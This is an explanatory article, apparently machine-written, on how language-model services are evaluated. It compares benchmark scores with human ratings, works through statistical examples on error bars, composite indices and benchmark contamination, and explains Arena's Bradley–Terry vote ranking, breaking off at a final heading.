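# Benchmark scores and human ratings in the evaluation of language-model services

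## What benchmark scores and human ratings measure

A language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Developers and buyers judge its quality in two main ways. They can set it tasks with known answers and count the correct ones, which gives a benchmark score, or they can show its output to people and ask how good it is, which gives a human rating. The two usually measure different things. Benchmark scores tend to measure whether answers are correct, while human ratings tend to measure what people thought of them. Neither establishes whether the model solved a customer's problem.

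### The model and the service

Part of the confusion comes from the word "model", which covers several things. A *base model* has only learned to continue text. Given a question, it may produce an answer or more questions, since both are plausible continuations. A *chat model* is a base model trained further to follow instructions and hold a conversation. OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes one way to do this. Contractors wrote example answers, and the researchers trained the base model GPT-3 to imitate them. Contractors then ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt, and the researchers trained another model to predict those rankings. Finally, they trained the chat model to produce answers that this predictor scored highly. Human preferences therefore shape a model trained this way before anyone evaluates it.

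The difference between base and chat models affects how to test them. *F-Eval* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for both, gave base models only the text to continue. It added a request such as "Please complete the text" only for chat models, because instructions can hamper a model that has never learned to follow them.

A *language-model service* is the product a customer uses, which consists of a chat model together with its instructions, tools, data sources, interface and users. Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Results-Actionability Gap*, interviewed 19 practitioners who build such products. Most of them use a model that another company supplies, and they have to evaluate the whole product, including the prompts, the document search and the screens. A score for the model alone does not transfer directly to the product. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be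 Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) reports a test in which the same scaffolding raised one model's score on one measure to the top of the scale and left another model's score unchanged.

A bank might build an assistant for its app by buying access to a chat model and adding written instructions, a search function over several hundred internal documents, and tools for looking up accounts, cancelling cards and ordering replacements. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark based on a similar, simulated bank called τ-Banking, with 698 documents and 97 customer tasks. In the paper's lead example, a customer has lost a wallet and wants the assistant to freeze a bank card, but the card's rules and transaction history require the assistant to cancel it instead. An assistant that freezes the card handles the case incorrectly, even if it does what the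 customer asked politely and immediately.

*Task success* means that the service did the user's task correctly, judged by an independent standard. *User satisfaction* is how good users say the service was, whether or not it did the task correctly. τ-Banking measures only task success. A program compares the final state of the bank's database with the state that the task requires. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which reuses these tasks, describes a further condition, that the assistant must also have told the customer every required fact. According to *Learning on the Job* (2026), this scoring is fully deterministic for all but one of the 97 tasks. A language model plays the customer, so there is no user satisfaction to measure.

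### Four items and how they produce a score

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, a set of 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. One mathematics question asks how many numbers are in the list 25, 26, …, 100 and offers 75, 76, 22 and 23. The answer is B, 76, because both ends count. The prompt ends with "Answer:", and the testing program compares the probabilities the model assigns to the letters A to D and counts the most probable letter as its choice. Blind guessing scores 25%. The researchers chose this format because free text is notoriously hard to evaluate.

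Code avoids that difficulty because it can be run. For *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) wrote a set of 164 programming problems called HumanEval. One problem gives the model the first line of a function and a description asking it to return a list with every element increased by 1, so that [1, 2, 3] becomes [2, 3, 4]. The model writes the rest. A program then runs the function against tests, 7.7 per problem on average, and the answer counts as correct if it passes. Comparing the text with a reference solution would have worked badly because different programs can do the same job. The researchers found that wrong programs often overlapped more with the reference text than correct ones did.

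Even with a strict rule, somebody has to decide how to count. HumanEval uses *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k attempts passes. If c out of n attempts pass, the estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

averaged over problems, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k items from n. For k = 1 this is just c/n. The researchers' model, Codex, solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt and 70.2% when any of 100 attempts could count. A bank has little use for the generous count, because a customer with a lost card does not get 100 attempts. Shi and colleagues therefore report *pass^k*, for which the assistant must succeed in all k independent trials. The best result in their March 2026 tests, on models that newer ones have since overtaken, was 25.52% for a single trial and 13.40% for four out of four. If every task had the same one-in-four chance, four successes in a row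 would occur about 0.4% of the time. The successes must therefore cluster on the same, presumably easier, tasks.

MMLU and HumanEval are *objective benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of tasks scored by rule, according to whether the output matches a known answer or passes a test. A *human rating* is a person's judgement of an output, given as a grade or a choice between two outputs.

A rater might read a customer's question about foreign transaction fees and the assistant's reply, then give the reply a 5 on a scale from 1 to 7. OpenAI's contractors used such a scale for overall quality and also answered eleven yes-or-no questions about each reply, including whether it made something up and whether it would be inappropriate for a customer assistant. They had detailed instructions, but a rater still has to decide what separates a 5 from a 6. Even on the simpler question of which answer was better,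 the contractors who produced the training data agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time. They also had not written the prompts, and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* acknowledges that a rater may misread what the user wanted.

*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known example of a choice between two outputs, a public website that compares language models. A visitor types any prompt and receives answers from two unnamed models side by side. The visitor then chooses one of four options: A is better, B is better, tie, or both are bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. The Bradley–Terry model can then turn many such votes into a ranking by converting wins and losses into one strength score per language model.

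Visitors use the "both are bad" button, unlike the others, to judge answers against their own standard, which changes over time. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed 1.26 million votes on pairs of models that had not changed between May 2023 and August 2024. In the fourteen pairs that visitors judged often in both years, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. The stronger model's share of the decisive votes showed no trend in 2024. If the bank's average grade falls from 5.6 to 5.3 over a year, then, the grade alone cannot show whether the assistant got worse or customers got used to better ones.

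### What "objective" and "subjective" mean in practice

Published evaluations often classify these methods as objective or subjective. *OpenCompass* (OpenCompass team, 2026), which describes an open-source evaluation platform from Shanghai AI Laboratory, defines objective evaluation as the kind used for tasks with definitive answers, such as multiple-choice questions, mathematics and code. Subjective evaluation is used for open-ended tasks, such as creative writing, that have no single right answer.

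By the OpenCompass team's definition, subjective evaluation typically relies on an *LLM judge*, a language model that grades outputs in place of a person. OpenCompass' *Subjective Evaluation Guidance* names human preference as the key criterion and explains that a model is used because human preferences are costly to collect. *CompassJudger-1* (Cao, Lam and colleagues, 2024) adds that human evaluations lack reproducibility. The judge either compares two answers, which yields a win rate, or grades one answer at a time. Either way, the resulting score is a prediction of human preference and needs to be checked against people's ratings before it can replace them.

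Objective evaluations sometimes use LLM judges too. A rule that looks for the letter B fails when a model writes out the right answer without the letter. For such cases, OpenCompass' guide *LLM as Judge Evaluation* describes giving a judge the question ("What is the capital of France?"), the reference answer ("Paris") and the model's reply, and having it return A for correct or B for incorrect. One option, the cascade, applies a rule first and passes only the rejected answers to the judge. In the guide's example, the rule accepts 70 answers out of 100, the judge accepts 15 of the other 30, and the reported accuracy is 85%. Because the judge never receives the 70 accepted answers, a cascade can raise the rule's score but cannot lower it. Comparing two "accuracy" figures therefore requires knowing whether both came from the same procedure.

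### Who judges, and what they judge

The headings "benchmark scores" and "human ratings" merge the question of who or what does the judging with the question of what is being judged, which may be correctness, preference, or the result for the user. *Survey of the State of the Art in Natural Language Generation* (2017) already merged them when it described methods that rely on human judgement as "hence subjective". But a bank employee who checks a quoted fee against the price list is judging correctness, and a second employee should reach the same verdict.

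For the bank assistant, every combination is possible:

| | Correctness | Preference | Result for the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | The quoted fee matches the price list | A word count favours the reply with the more varied vocabulary | The database lists the lost card as cancelled |
| LLM judge | A model compares the reply with a reference answer | A model picks the better of two replies | A model reads the conversation and decides whether it solved the problem |
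| Person | An employee checks the reply against bank policy | A customer picks one of two unlabelled replies | A case worker reviews the account afterwards |

A word count is a poor guide to what customers like, but Sun and colleagues used dictionaries to score the variety of a model's vocabulary.

*The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* (Shimorina and Belz, 2021), a form for documenting experiments with human evaluators, has separate entries for three distinctions. The first is between *correctness*, where one can state in general when an output is as good as it can be, as with grammar, and *goodness*, where one can only tell which of two outputs is better, as with fluency. The second is between objective and subjective assessment, and an assessment counts as objective if repeating it always gives the same result. The third is between *intrinsic* evaluation, which assesses the output alone,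 and *extrinsic* evaluation, which assesses its effect on something else. The 2017 survey illustrates this third distinction with weather reports for an offshore oil platform, where checking whether a report reads well is intrinsic evaluation and checking whether it helps the crew make sound decisions is extrinsic.

Their form also covers people who take part in an evaluation without judging anything. Suppose the bank asks 50 customers to dispute a card payment with the assistant's help, and a program then checks whether each dispute is on file with the right payment and amount. This measurement is objective, although the bank could not make it without people. The bank can also ask the same customers for a grade from 1 to 7. Suppose 31 disputes are correct and 44 customers give a 6 or a 7. Only six customers gave a lower grade, so at least 13 of the 19 customers whose disputes were wrong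 or missing still gave a 6 or a 7.

Van der Maden and colleagues give the example of "helpfulness", which a team might measure by task completion, satisfaction scores or quality ratings, each of which captures a different part of it. A claim that an assistant is "more helpful" means little unless readers know which of these its makers measured.

### Measuring agreement between two scores

Whether two scores agree across a group of models is an empirical question, and researchers usually answer it with a correlation coefficient. Both common coefficients run from −1 to 1. *Pearson correlation* measures how closely the points lie to a straight line. With x and y as the two scores and x̄ and ȳ as their means,

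r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²].

*Rank correlation*, here in Spearman's version, ignores the size of the gaps and compares only the order. With n models, no ties, and d as the difference between a model's two ranks,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)].

The OpenCompass team's results include these five models. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, and AIME 2025 is a set of competition mathematics problems. The arithmetic would be the same if one column held human ratings.

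| Model | IFEval | Rank | AIME 2025 | Rank | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 94.64 | 1 | 94.06 | 3 | −2 |
| GLM-5 | 93.16 | 2 | 95.83 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 92.79 | 3 | 93.44 | 4 | −1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 91.68 | 4 | 96.04 | 1 | 3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 80.96 | 5 | 22.40 | 5 | 0 |

The means are 90.65 and 80.35. The products of the deviations add up to 699.3 and the squared deviations to 121.8 and 4,203.3, so Pearson's r is 699.3 / 715.4, or 0.98. The squared rank differences add up to 14, so Spearman's ρ is 1 − 84/120 = 0.30. Agreement between the same ten numbers therefore looks near-perfect when measured by r but rather weak when measured by ρ.

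The correlation is very high mainly because of Gemma, which is far behind on both tests and alone contributes 561 of the 699.3 in the numerator. Without it, r falls to −0.51 and ρ to −0.40. These negative values are poor evidence that mathematical skill harms instruction-following, since the four remaining models lie within three points of each other on both tests. But they do show that a very high correlation can come mostly from including a weak model, in which case it is almost no help to a buyer choosing among the strong ones.

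Correlations also depend on what each data point represents. In the table, each point is a model, whereas Sun and colleagues computed both coefficients over about 300 sampled items when they checked their automatic scores against human judgement. Their check tests whether a method can tell good individual answers from bad ones. A method can do poorly at that and still rank whole models correctly, because errors on single answers partly cancel in an average.

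## Why base models are compared with objective benchmarks

A developer has to choose between versions of a model long before anyone can hold a conversation with one. A common early decision is which collection of text to train on. The developer trains a small base model on each candidate collection, tests these models, and trains the large model on the collection that gave the best results. Human ratings are of little use here, mainly because a base model does not produce output that people could sensibly rate, but also because they are slow and expensive to collect.

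### Scoring a base model

A base model only continues text, so the tester starts the prompt with a few solved examples, often five, to show it the pattern of a question followed by its answer. The prompt then gives the test question and ends with "Answer:", which makes an answer the most plausible continuation.

The model usually does not have to write anything, because the testing program compares the probabilities of the answer options, as it does with MMLU's letters. For an option several pieces long, the program adds up the logarithms of the probabilities, each given the text before it:

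ℓ(option) = Σ log P(piece | prompt and earlier pieces).

The option with the highest score counts as the model's choice. Accuracy is the share of questions on which that choice is correct.

Raw totals favour short options, because every extra piece lowers the sum. Suppose the question is what a bank charges a customer who spends more than the account holds, and a model gives these invented values:

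| Option | Characters | Total ℓ | ℓ per character |
|---|---|---|---|
| an overdraft fee | 16 | −6.4 | −0.40 |
| a parking fine | 14 | −9.8 | −0.70 |
| income tax | 10 | −8.0 | −0.80 |
| rent | 4 | −4.0 | −1.00 |

The model wrongly chooses "rent" if the options are compared by total score, but correctly chooses the overdraft fee if they are compared by score per character. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) describes other corrections, such as subtracting the score that the option would get without the question, which removes the advantage of common phrases.

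In this *cloze* form, the prompt does not list the alternatives. MMLU's lettered form does, but a small model may not have learned to handle it. In *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026) compared such choices on 26 base models of 2 billion parameters each. Nobody knows the true ranking of such models, so they preferred setups whose scores rose during training, were clearly above chance, and ranked the models consistently from one saved version to the next. The cloze form won 76% of its comparisons and the lettered form 20%. On three larger models, the gap narrowed to 61% versus 38%.

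Accuracy is a coarse measure early in training because it changes only when the correct answer becomes the model's most probable one. The probability of the correct answer can rise for weeks before that happens. This probability was the better measure in 93% of comparisons for the small models, but in only 63% for the larger ones.

Chat models are normally tested differently. *Global PIQA* (2025), a commonsense benchmark in more than 100 languages, compares option probabilities for base models but has chat models write out an answer. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026) could use probabilities only for models with downloadable weights, since they are not available for closed models.

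### Why human ratings of a base model reveal little

Suppose a customer asks about card fees and a base model continues with three more questions on the same subject. A rater would probably give this the lowest grade, even if the model assigns the correct fee a very high probability. Solved examples in the prompt would make the output look more like an answer, but the grade would then depend partly on how well the examples were chosen.

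Later training also changes most of what raters see. OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that contractors preferred the answers of a further-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the base model GPT-3, which has 175 billion. The contractors were mostly seeing the effect of the further training, which OpenAI also gave to a version of the larger model. Their preference therefore does not show that the smaller model was the better one to build on.

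*OLMES* (2024), a proposed standard for these tests, explains that developers use multiple-choice questions to gauge a base model's potential before committing to further training. Writing, mathematics and coding tasks tend to be less informative for small models and early in training. Whether a high score at this stage leads to a service that people like depends on how closely benchmarks track human preference.

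Developers still release and compare base models in 2026, although there seems to be no public count of how many. The three larger models that Qian and colleagues tested come from open projects: OLMo 3 from the Allen Institute for AI, Apertus from Swiss public institutions, and Prelude from the European OpenEuroLLM project. *Global PIQA* notes that nearly all proprietary models on offer are chat models. Their makers presumably compare base models internally, but buyers rarely have a reason to.

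### How small a difference a benchmark can detect

*OpenCompass* describes objective evaluation as efficient, cheap and fully reproducible. Once someone has written the questions, testing another model takes only computing time. Qian and colleagues tested 11 saved versions of each of their 26 small models, 286 in all, on at least 14 tasks each. Most research groups could not collect human ratings on that scale.

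The other advantage is precision. A benchmark's questions are a sample from all the questions that its authors might have asked, so a different sample would have given a somewhat different score. For questions marked right or wrong, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of an accuracy p on n questions as

SE = √[p(1 − p) / n].

The standard error of an 80% score on 1,000 questions is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000) = 0.0126, or about 1.3 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, from about 77.5% to 82.5%. Halving the standard error requires four times as many questions.

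Now suppose a second model scores 82%. If the two models had answered different samples of 1,000 questions, the standard error of the difference would be √(1.26² + 1.21²), or 1.75 points. The 2-point lead would then be only 1.1 standard errors, which could easily be luck.

Testing both models on the same questions removes much of this noise, because a hard sample lowers both scores. Suppose both are right on 770 questions and both wrong on 150. The second model alone is right on 50, and the first alone on 30. Only those 80 disagreements carry information about which model is better. If d is the share of questions on which they disagree and δ is the difference in accuracy,

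SE(paired) = √[(d − δ²) / n] = √[(0.08 − 0.0004) / 1,000],

which is 0.9 points. The same 2-point lead is now 2.2 standard errors, enough to pass the usual threshold of 1.96.

When models write out their answers, averaging over repeated answers to each question also helps, since a model may answer differently each time. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calculates the effect for HumanEval's 164 problems. For two models scoring near 50%, an unpaired test needs a gap of about 11 points to tell them apart. Pairing lowers this to 8, and pairing combined with averaging lowers it to between 2 and 4. Base models don't need repeated answers if they are scored on the probability they assign to the correct answer, because that score involves no random draw. In one of Miller's examples, this cuts the variance by two thirds compared with marking a single written answer.

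The simple formula for the standard error fails when questions are related. MGSM consists of 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, and a model that cannot solve a problem in German will often fail it in French. Miller obtained a standard error of 0.86 points by treating the 2,500 questions as independent, but grouping the versions of each problem together raised it to 1.62. For DROP, which asks many questions about each passage of text, the correct standard error was three times the one from the simple formula.

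Many published comparisons account for none of this. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 benchmark papers from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, and only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Reported errors may also be too small. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small. If the 1.3 points above were 50% too small, the true figure would be about 2.5.

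### Merging many scores into one

With dozens of scores per model, a developer usually wants an average. The scores need a common scale first, because 70% means less on a test with two options than on one with four. One correction that Qian and colleagues examine sets guessing to 0 and a perfect score to 1:

rescaled score = (score − chance) / (1 − chance).

The 70% becomes 60% on the four-option test and 40% on the two-option test. The average of such scores is a *composite index*, a weighted sum of several scores.

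The best-known indices now cover chat models. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, publishes the Intelligence Index. Version 5 combines nine evaluations in four equally weighted categories. Its prompts contain instructions but no solved examples, so it would not be a sensible test of a base model.

| Category (25% each) | Evaluations and their share of the index |
|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase 15%, AutomationBench-AA 5%, GDP.pdf 5% |
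| Coding | FrontierCode 15%, Terminal-Bench 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science 15%, CritPt 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience 15%, HLE-Diamond 10% |

The index is less objective than it looks. Language models do some or all of the grading in AA-Briefcase, GDP.pdf, FrontierCode and HLE-Diamond, which together make up 45% of the total. AA-Briefcase produces an Elo rating, a strength score based largely on comparisons between pairs of submissions, rather than a percentage. The company converts this rating by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000, so a rating of 1,000 enters the index as 25%.

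An average can hide large differences between a model's scores on different kinds of task. In a worked example from the AI researcher Raschka, Mistral Large 4 scores 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general ability. The mean is 26.05, and the official total is 26.0. A company that wants help with office documents should give more weight to the knowledge-work score than a general ranking does, and a laboratory should give more weight to the science score.

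A small lead on the index, such as one point, is also weak evidence that one model is better. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) put Gemini 4 Carbon at 60 and Claude Opus 5.5 at 59. Terminal-Bench-Science, which makes up 15% of the index, has 70 tasks. For a model that solves half of them, the simple formula gives a standard error of 6.0 points, or 0.9 points on the index. Attempting each task three times and giving both models the same questions would reduce the noise in the comparison, but the other eight evaluations add noise of their own.

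The Epoch Capabilities Index solves a different problem: models from different years have rarely taken the same tests. Epoch AI, a research group, draws on 41 benchmarks and uses the models that took several of them to work out which are harder. The method, which *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) introduced, resembles the one that lets examiners compare students who sat different papers. A model with capability C should score

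1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

on a benchmark with difficulty D and slope α. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%. The slope determines how quickly the score changes around that point. Two of Epoch AI's benchmarks, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model with a capability of 150 should score 59% on the first and 72% on the second. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 35 points of capability on WeirdML and only 13 on ARC-AGI, so ARC-AGI separates models of similar strength better but over a narrower range.

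The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and gives every other model a 90% interval relative to those two. The calculation also assumes that one number can describe a model's ability. A single number is convenient for tracking progress over years, but it won't show that a model is unusually good at one thing.

### Leaked questions, ceilings and doubtful labels

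A base model learns from enormous amounts of text, much of it from the web, where benchmark questions and their answers also appear. If the model has already seen them, a high score may reflect memory. Models did significantly worse on new questions written to resemble those in GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems. Bean and colleagues think leaked questions are the likely explanation. They add that a benchmark can become less reliable even without a leak, because developers keep the training methods that happen to raise scores on it.

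Keeping the questions secret makes memorisation less likely. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report on a series of puzzle benchmarks, explains that the benchmarks' organisers report the best scores only on tasks they have not released publicly. However, outsiders then have to trust the organisers about the quality of the questions.

Benchmarks also become too easy. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple turn-based games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. In spring 2026, The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reported that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 both scored below 1%. By September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported 99.9%, along with 98% on the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath. Once several models score this close to the top, the test can hardly rank them. Replacements are also hard to write. Lambert (2026), in *Artificial Analysis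 v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, argues that developers know much more about raising scores than anyone knows about making a meaningful benchmark for the strongest models.

A deeper difficulty is whether a test measures what its name suggests, which researchers call *construct validity*. Most of the papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed defined what they were testing, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested or vague. Only 53.4% of the papers offered evidence that the benchmark measured the intended ability, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. The reviewers give the example of AIME, a mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its problems use numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a good score does not predict how a model will handle harder arithmetic.

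Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested benchmark labels such as "reasoning" and "knowledge" by running 53 chat models on 56 benchmarks. If reasoning and knowledge are separate abilities, two reasoning tests should rank the models more alike than a reasoning test and a knowledge test do, but often they did not. Many developers use BBQ to report social bias, yet ranking the models by BBQ accuracy gave an order closer to those from reasoning tests than to those from other bias tests.

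This result weakens the case for reading a "reasoning" score as a measure of reasoning in particular. It is less of a problem for a general index, since tests that rank models alike can reasonably be averaged. Part of the overlap may come from the choice of models. The open models ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters, and very weak models come last on almost every test, as Gemma did in the earlier example.

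### One model, several scores

Even on a valid, secret and difficult benchmark, a model's score depends on the setup. Qian and colleagues ranked six Norwegian base models that differed only in their training text, using the same tasks under two reasonable setups. One used the cloze form and accuracy. The other used lettered options and the probability of the correct answer, and combined the tasks differently. The two rankings disagreed on the order of 12 of the 15 pairs of models. This gives a Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, of −0.6. The text collection that came first under one setup came last under the other, so a developer choosing text for a large model could have picked a different collection depending on the setup.

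*OLMES* therefore calls a bare statement of a model's percentage score on a benchmark "generally uninterpretable". The problem also affects finished products. In *Even good leaderboards may not be useful, because they are gamed*, Reiter reports that Alejandro Cuadron reran OpenAI's model o1 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, and got much lower scores than OpenAI had reported. Reiter concludes that OpenAI had adjusted the test in its own favour, though he concedes that the changes could perhaps be justified.

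The clearest recent case is ARC-AGI-3, because its organisers published both results. In their standard setup, the only thing a model carries forward through a game is the notes it has written for itself. The adapted setup uses features that the model's maker designed: it preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores for one model at different settings for how much it reasons:

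| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The 99.9% that OpenAI announced is the highest score in the right-hand column. In the standard setup, the effort setting alone changes the score by 45 points, and a little reasoning gives a lower score than none. In the adapted setup, the effort setting hardly changes the score. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), published in July, described the same effect with the same two features in the earlier GPT-5.6.

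The gap was still there in November. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that the newer GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100%, but only with the adapted setup. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026), quotes ARC Prize's figure of 70.3% for the standard setup.

Both scores are correct. ARC Prize uses the standard setup to compare models from different companies under the same conditions, and the adapted setup to measure how well a model does with its maker's own tools. A buyer who will run GPT-6.2 Astra with those features switched on has good reason to look at the 100% score. But comparing that score with a competitor's score from the standard setup would not isolate the difference between the models, because the adapted setup raised GPT-6.2 Astra's score by 30 points.

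## How human votes are turned into a model ranking

A *preference leaderboard* ranks models by many people's choices between two outputs. The best known is Arena, a public website that Chiang and colleagues described under its original name, Chatbot Arena, and that later operated as LMArena. A model's score depends only on how often visitors preferred its answers and which models it competed against, since nobody marks the answers right or wrong. Turning votes into a ranking therefore requires a statistical model.

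### From a prompt to the leaderboard

When a visitor asks a question on Arena, the site draws two models to answer anonymously, and the visitor can keep chatting with both before voting. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the site draws new models after each vote, even if the visitor stays in the same chat. Visitors can also pick two models by name to compare, but those votes do not count towards the ranking.

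Arena draws models at random, but their chances are not always equal. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, the site's current policy, describes a public model's chance of selection as "typically uniform", with adjustments for the integrity of the leaderboard and for user experience. Chiang and colleagues tried favouring pairs whose results were still uncertain. In a simulation based on real votes, this method needed 4,400 votes to estimate win rates as precisely as purely random selection did with 6,800. For the models' overall scores, it saved only about 5% of the votes.

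Arena then discards some votes. Chiang and colleagues removed conversations that mentioned a model's name or its maker. Since September 2025, the site has also dropped votes from people with statistically anomalous voting patterns, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). Chiang and colleagues had tested one such filter in their 2024 paper, which compares a person's votes with earlier votes on the same pairs. They ran it on 25 ordinary users and 25 who had entered garbled text or typed "hi" a hundred times. A strict setting caught 13 of the 25 bad users and wrongly flagged one ordinary user, while a looser setting caught 21 but wrongly flagged eight ordinary users.

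Some votes come from people who did not set out to compare models. Since March 2026, Arena has turned 10% of ordinary one-model chats into comparisons, and since May it has counted these votes. Voters favoured the answer on the left, and a model had an advantage if the earlier replies in the chat came from a model by the same maker. Arena estimates both biases and removes them when it calculates the scores.

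On 22 November 2026, Arena (2026) listed 9,241,799 votes on 427 models in its text ranking. Each vote compares two models, so each model had about 43,000 votes on average. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was first with 1,527 points and Gemini 4 Argon second with 1,520. Angelopoulos, in *$100M in eight months*, reports more than 82 million votes and 10 million monthly visitors for the whole platform, which also ranks models for images, video, search and code.

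### The Bradley–Terry model

A simple count of wins would favour models that happened to meet weak opponents. The *Bradley–Terry model* avoids this by giving each model i a positive strength π and assuming that the odds of i beating j are π_i to π_j. The probability of a win is then

P(i beats j) = π_i / (π_i + π_j).

Odds therefore multiply along a chain, because (π_A/π_B) × (π_B/π_C) = π_A/π_C. The win rates Chiang and colleagues published allow a rough check. GPT-4 Turbo beat an older GPT-4 in 68% of their battles, which is odds of 2.13, and the older GPT-4 beat Claude 2.1 in 59%, which is odds of 1.44. The product is 3.06, so GPT-4 Turbo should have beaten Claude 2.1 in about 75% of their battles, and it actually won 76%.

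Multiplying odds is awkward, so leaderboards use a logarithmic scale, on which the odds become differences. Arena's scale follows the convention of chess ratings, where π = 10^(R/400) and R is the published score:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_i − R_j)/400)).

A lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, or a predicted win rate of 91%. The predictions depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 100 points to every model would leave them unchanged. A score of 1,527 is therefore meaningful only in comparison with other models' scores.

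For a lead of 100 points, the odds are 10^0.25 = 1.78 and the stronger model should win 64% of decisive votes. For 20 points, the odds are 10^0.05 = 1.12 and the share is about 53%. How many votes would it take to tell that from an even match? The standard error of a share is the same as for benchmark accuracy, so the 95% interval around 53% excludes 50% when

1.96 × √(0.53 × 0.47 / n) < 0.03,

which requires n to be at least 1,064, or some 1,100 votes between the two models. The table repeats the calculation with unrounded shares.

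| Lead in points | Expected share of wins | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 7 (first against second place, November 2026) | 51.0% | 9,500 |
| 20 | 52.9% | 1,160 |
| 34 (first against fifteenth place) | 54.9% | 400 |
| 100 | 64.0% | 45 |

These figures are minimums because they assume that the sample shows exactly the expected share, and a real sample will fall short of it about half the time. An 80% chance of detecting a true share of 53% takes about 2,200 votes. But the votes need not all be between the same two models, since results against common opponents also count.

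The leading models in the table are close. Someone comparing answers from Gemini 4 Carbon and the fifteenth-placed model, Muse Spark 1.2, would be expected to prefer Muse Spark 1.2 about 45% of the time.

### Fitting the scores to the votes

Arena chooses the scores that make the recorded votes most probable, a method called maximum likelihood. In the simplest form, without ties or weights, each model's expected number of wins under these scores equals its actual number.

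Suppose voters compare three models, A, B and C, 100 times per pair. A beats B, B beats C, and A beats C, each by 60 votes to 40, so A has 120 wins, B has 100 and C has 80. The best fit puts A 47 points above B and B 47 points above C. It predicts that A beats B 56.7% of the time and C 63.3% of the time, which gives A the correct total of 120 wins but matches neither of its actual results. No set of scores could match all three results, because under the rating model, if A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, A must beat C 69% of the time.

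When the Bradley–Terry model fits the votes imperfectly, the scores depend on which pairs met most often. Because some pairs are drawn more often than others, Chiang and colleagues weight each vote by the inverse of its pair's chance of being drawn, which gives every pair the same influence on the scores. The University of Michigan's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) reports on a comparison of ranking methods in which Bradley–Terry was accurate only if every model had a similar number of comparisons. Glicko, a system from competitive gaming, was more consistent. LMArena has since released the code it uses, which includes a reweighting step for models with fewer comparisons. Reweighting can remove the distortion, but these models' scores stay less certain because they are based on fewer votes.

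The uncertainty is easy to estimate. Near an even match, one percentage point of wins is worth about 7 points on the scale, so the 95% interval for a model with n decisive votes is roughly

± 681 / √n points,

if its opponents' scores are already well known. That is 22 points after 1,000 votes, the minimum for a place on the leaderboard, and 3 points after 43,000. Arena's own intervals use a more robust formula that stays valid in large samples even if Bradley–Terry is not exactly right.

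Arena also publishes a *rank spread*, the best and worst ranks compatible with the intervals. A model's best possible rank is 1 plus the number of models whose entire interval lies above its interval. Its worst is 1 plus the number of other models whose interval extends above the lower end of its interval. The four leaders in November had 1,527, 1,520, 1,512 and 1,512 points. If all four had intervals of ±5, second-placed Gemini 4 Argon would have a rank spread from 1 to 4.

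### What the ranking assumes

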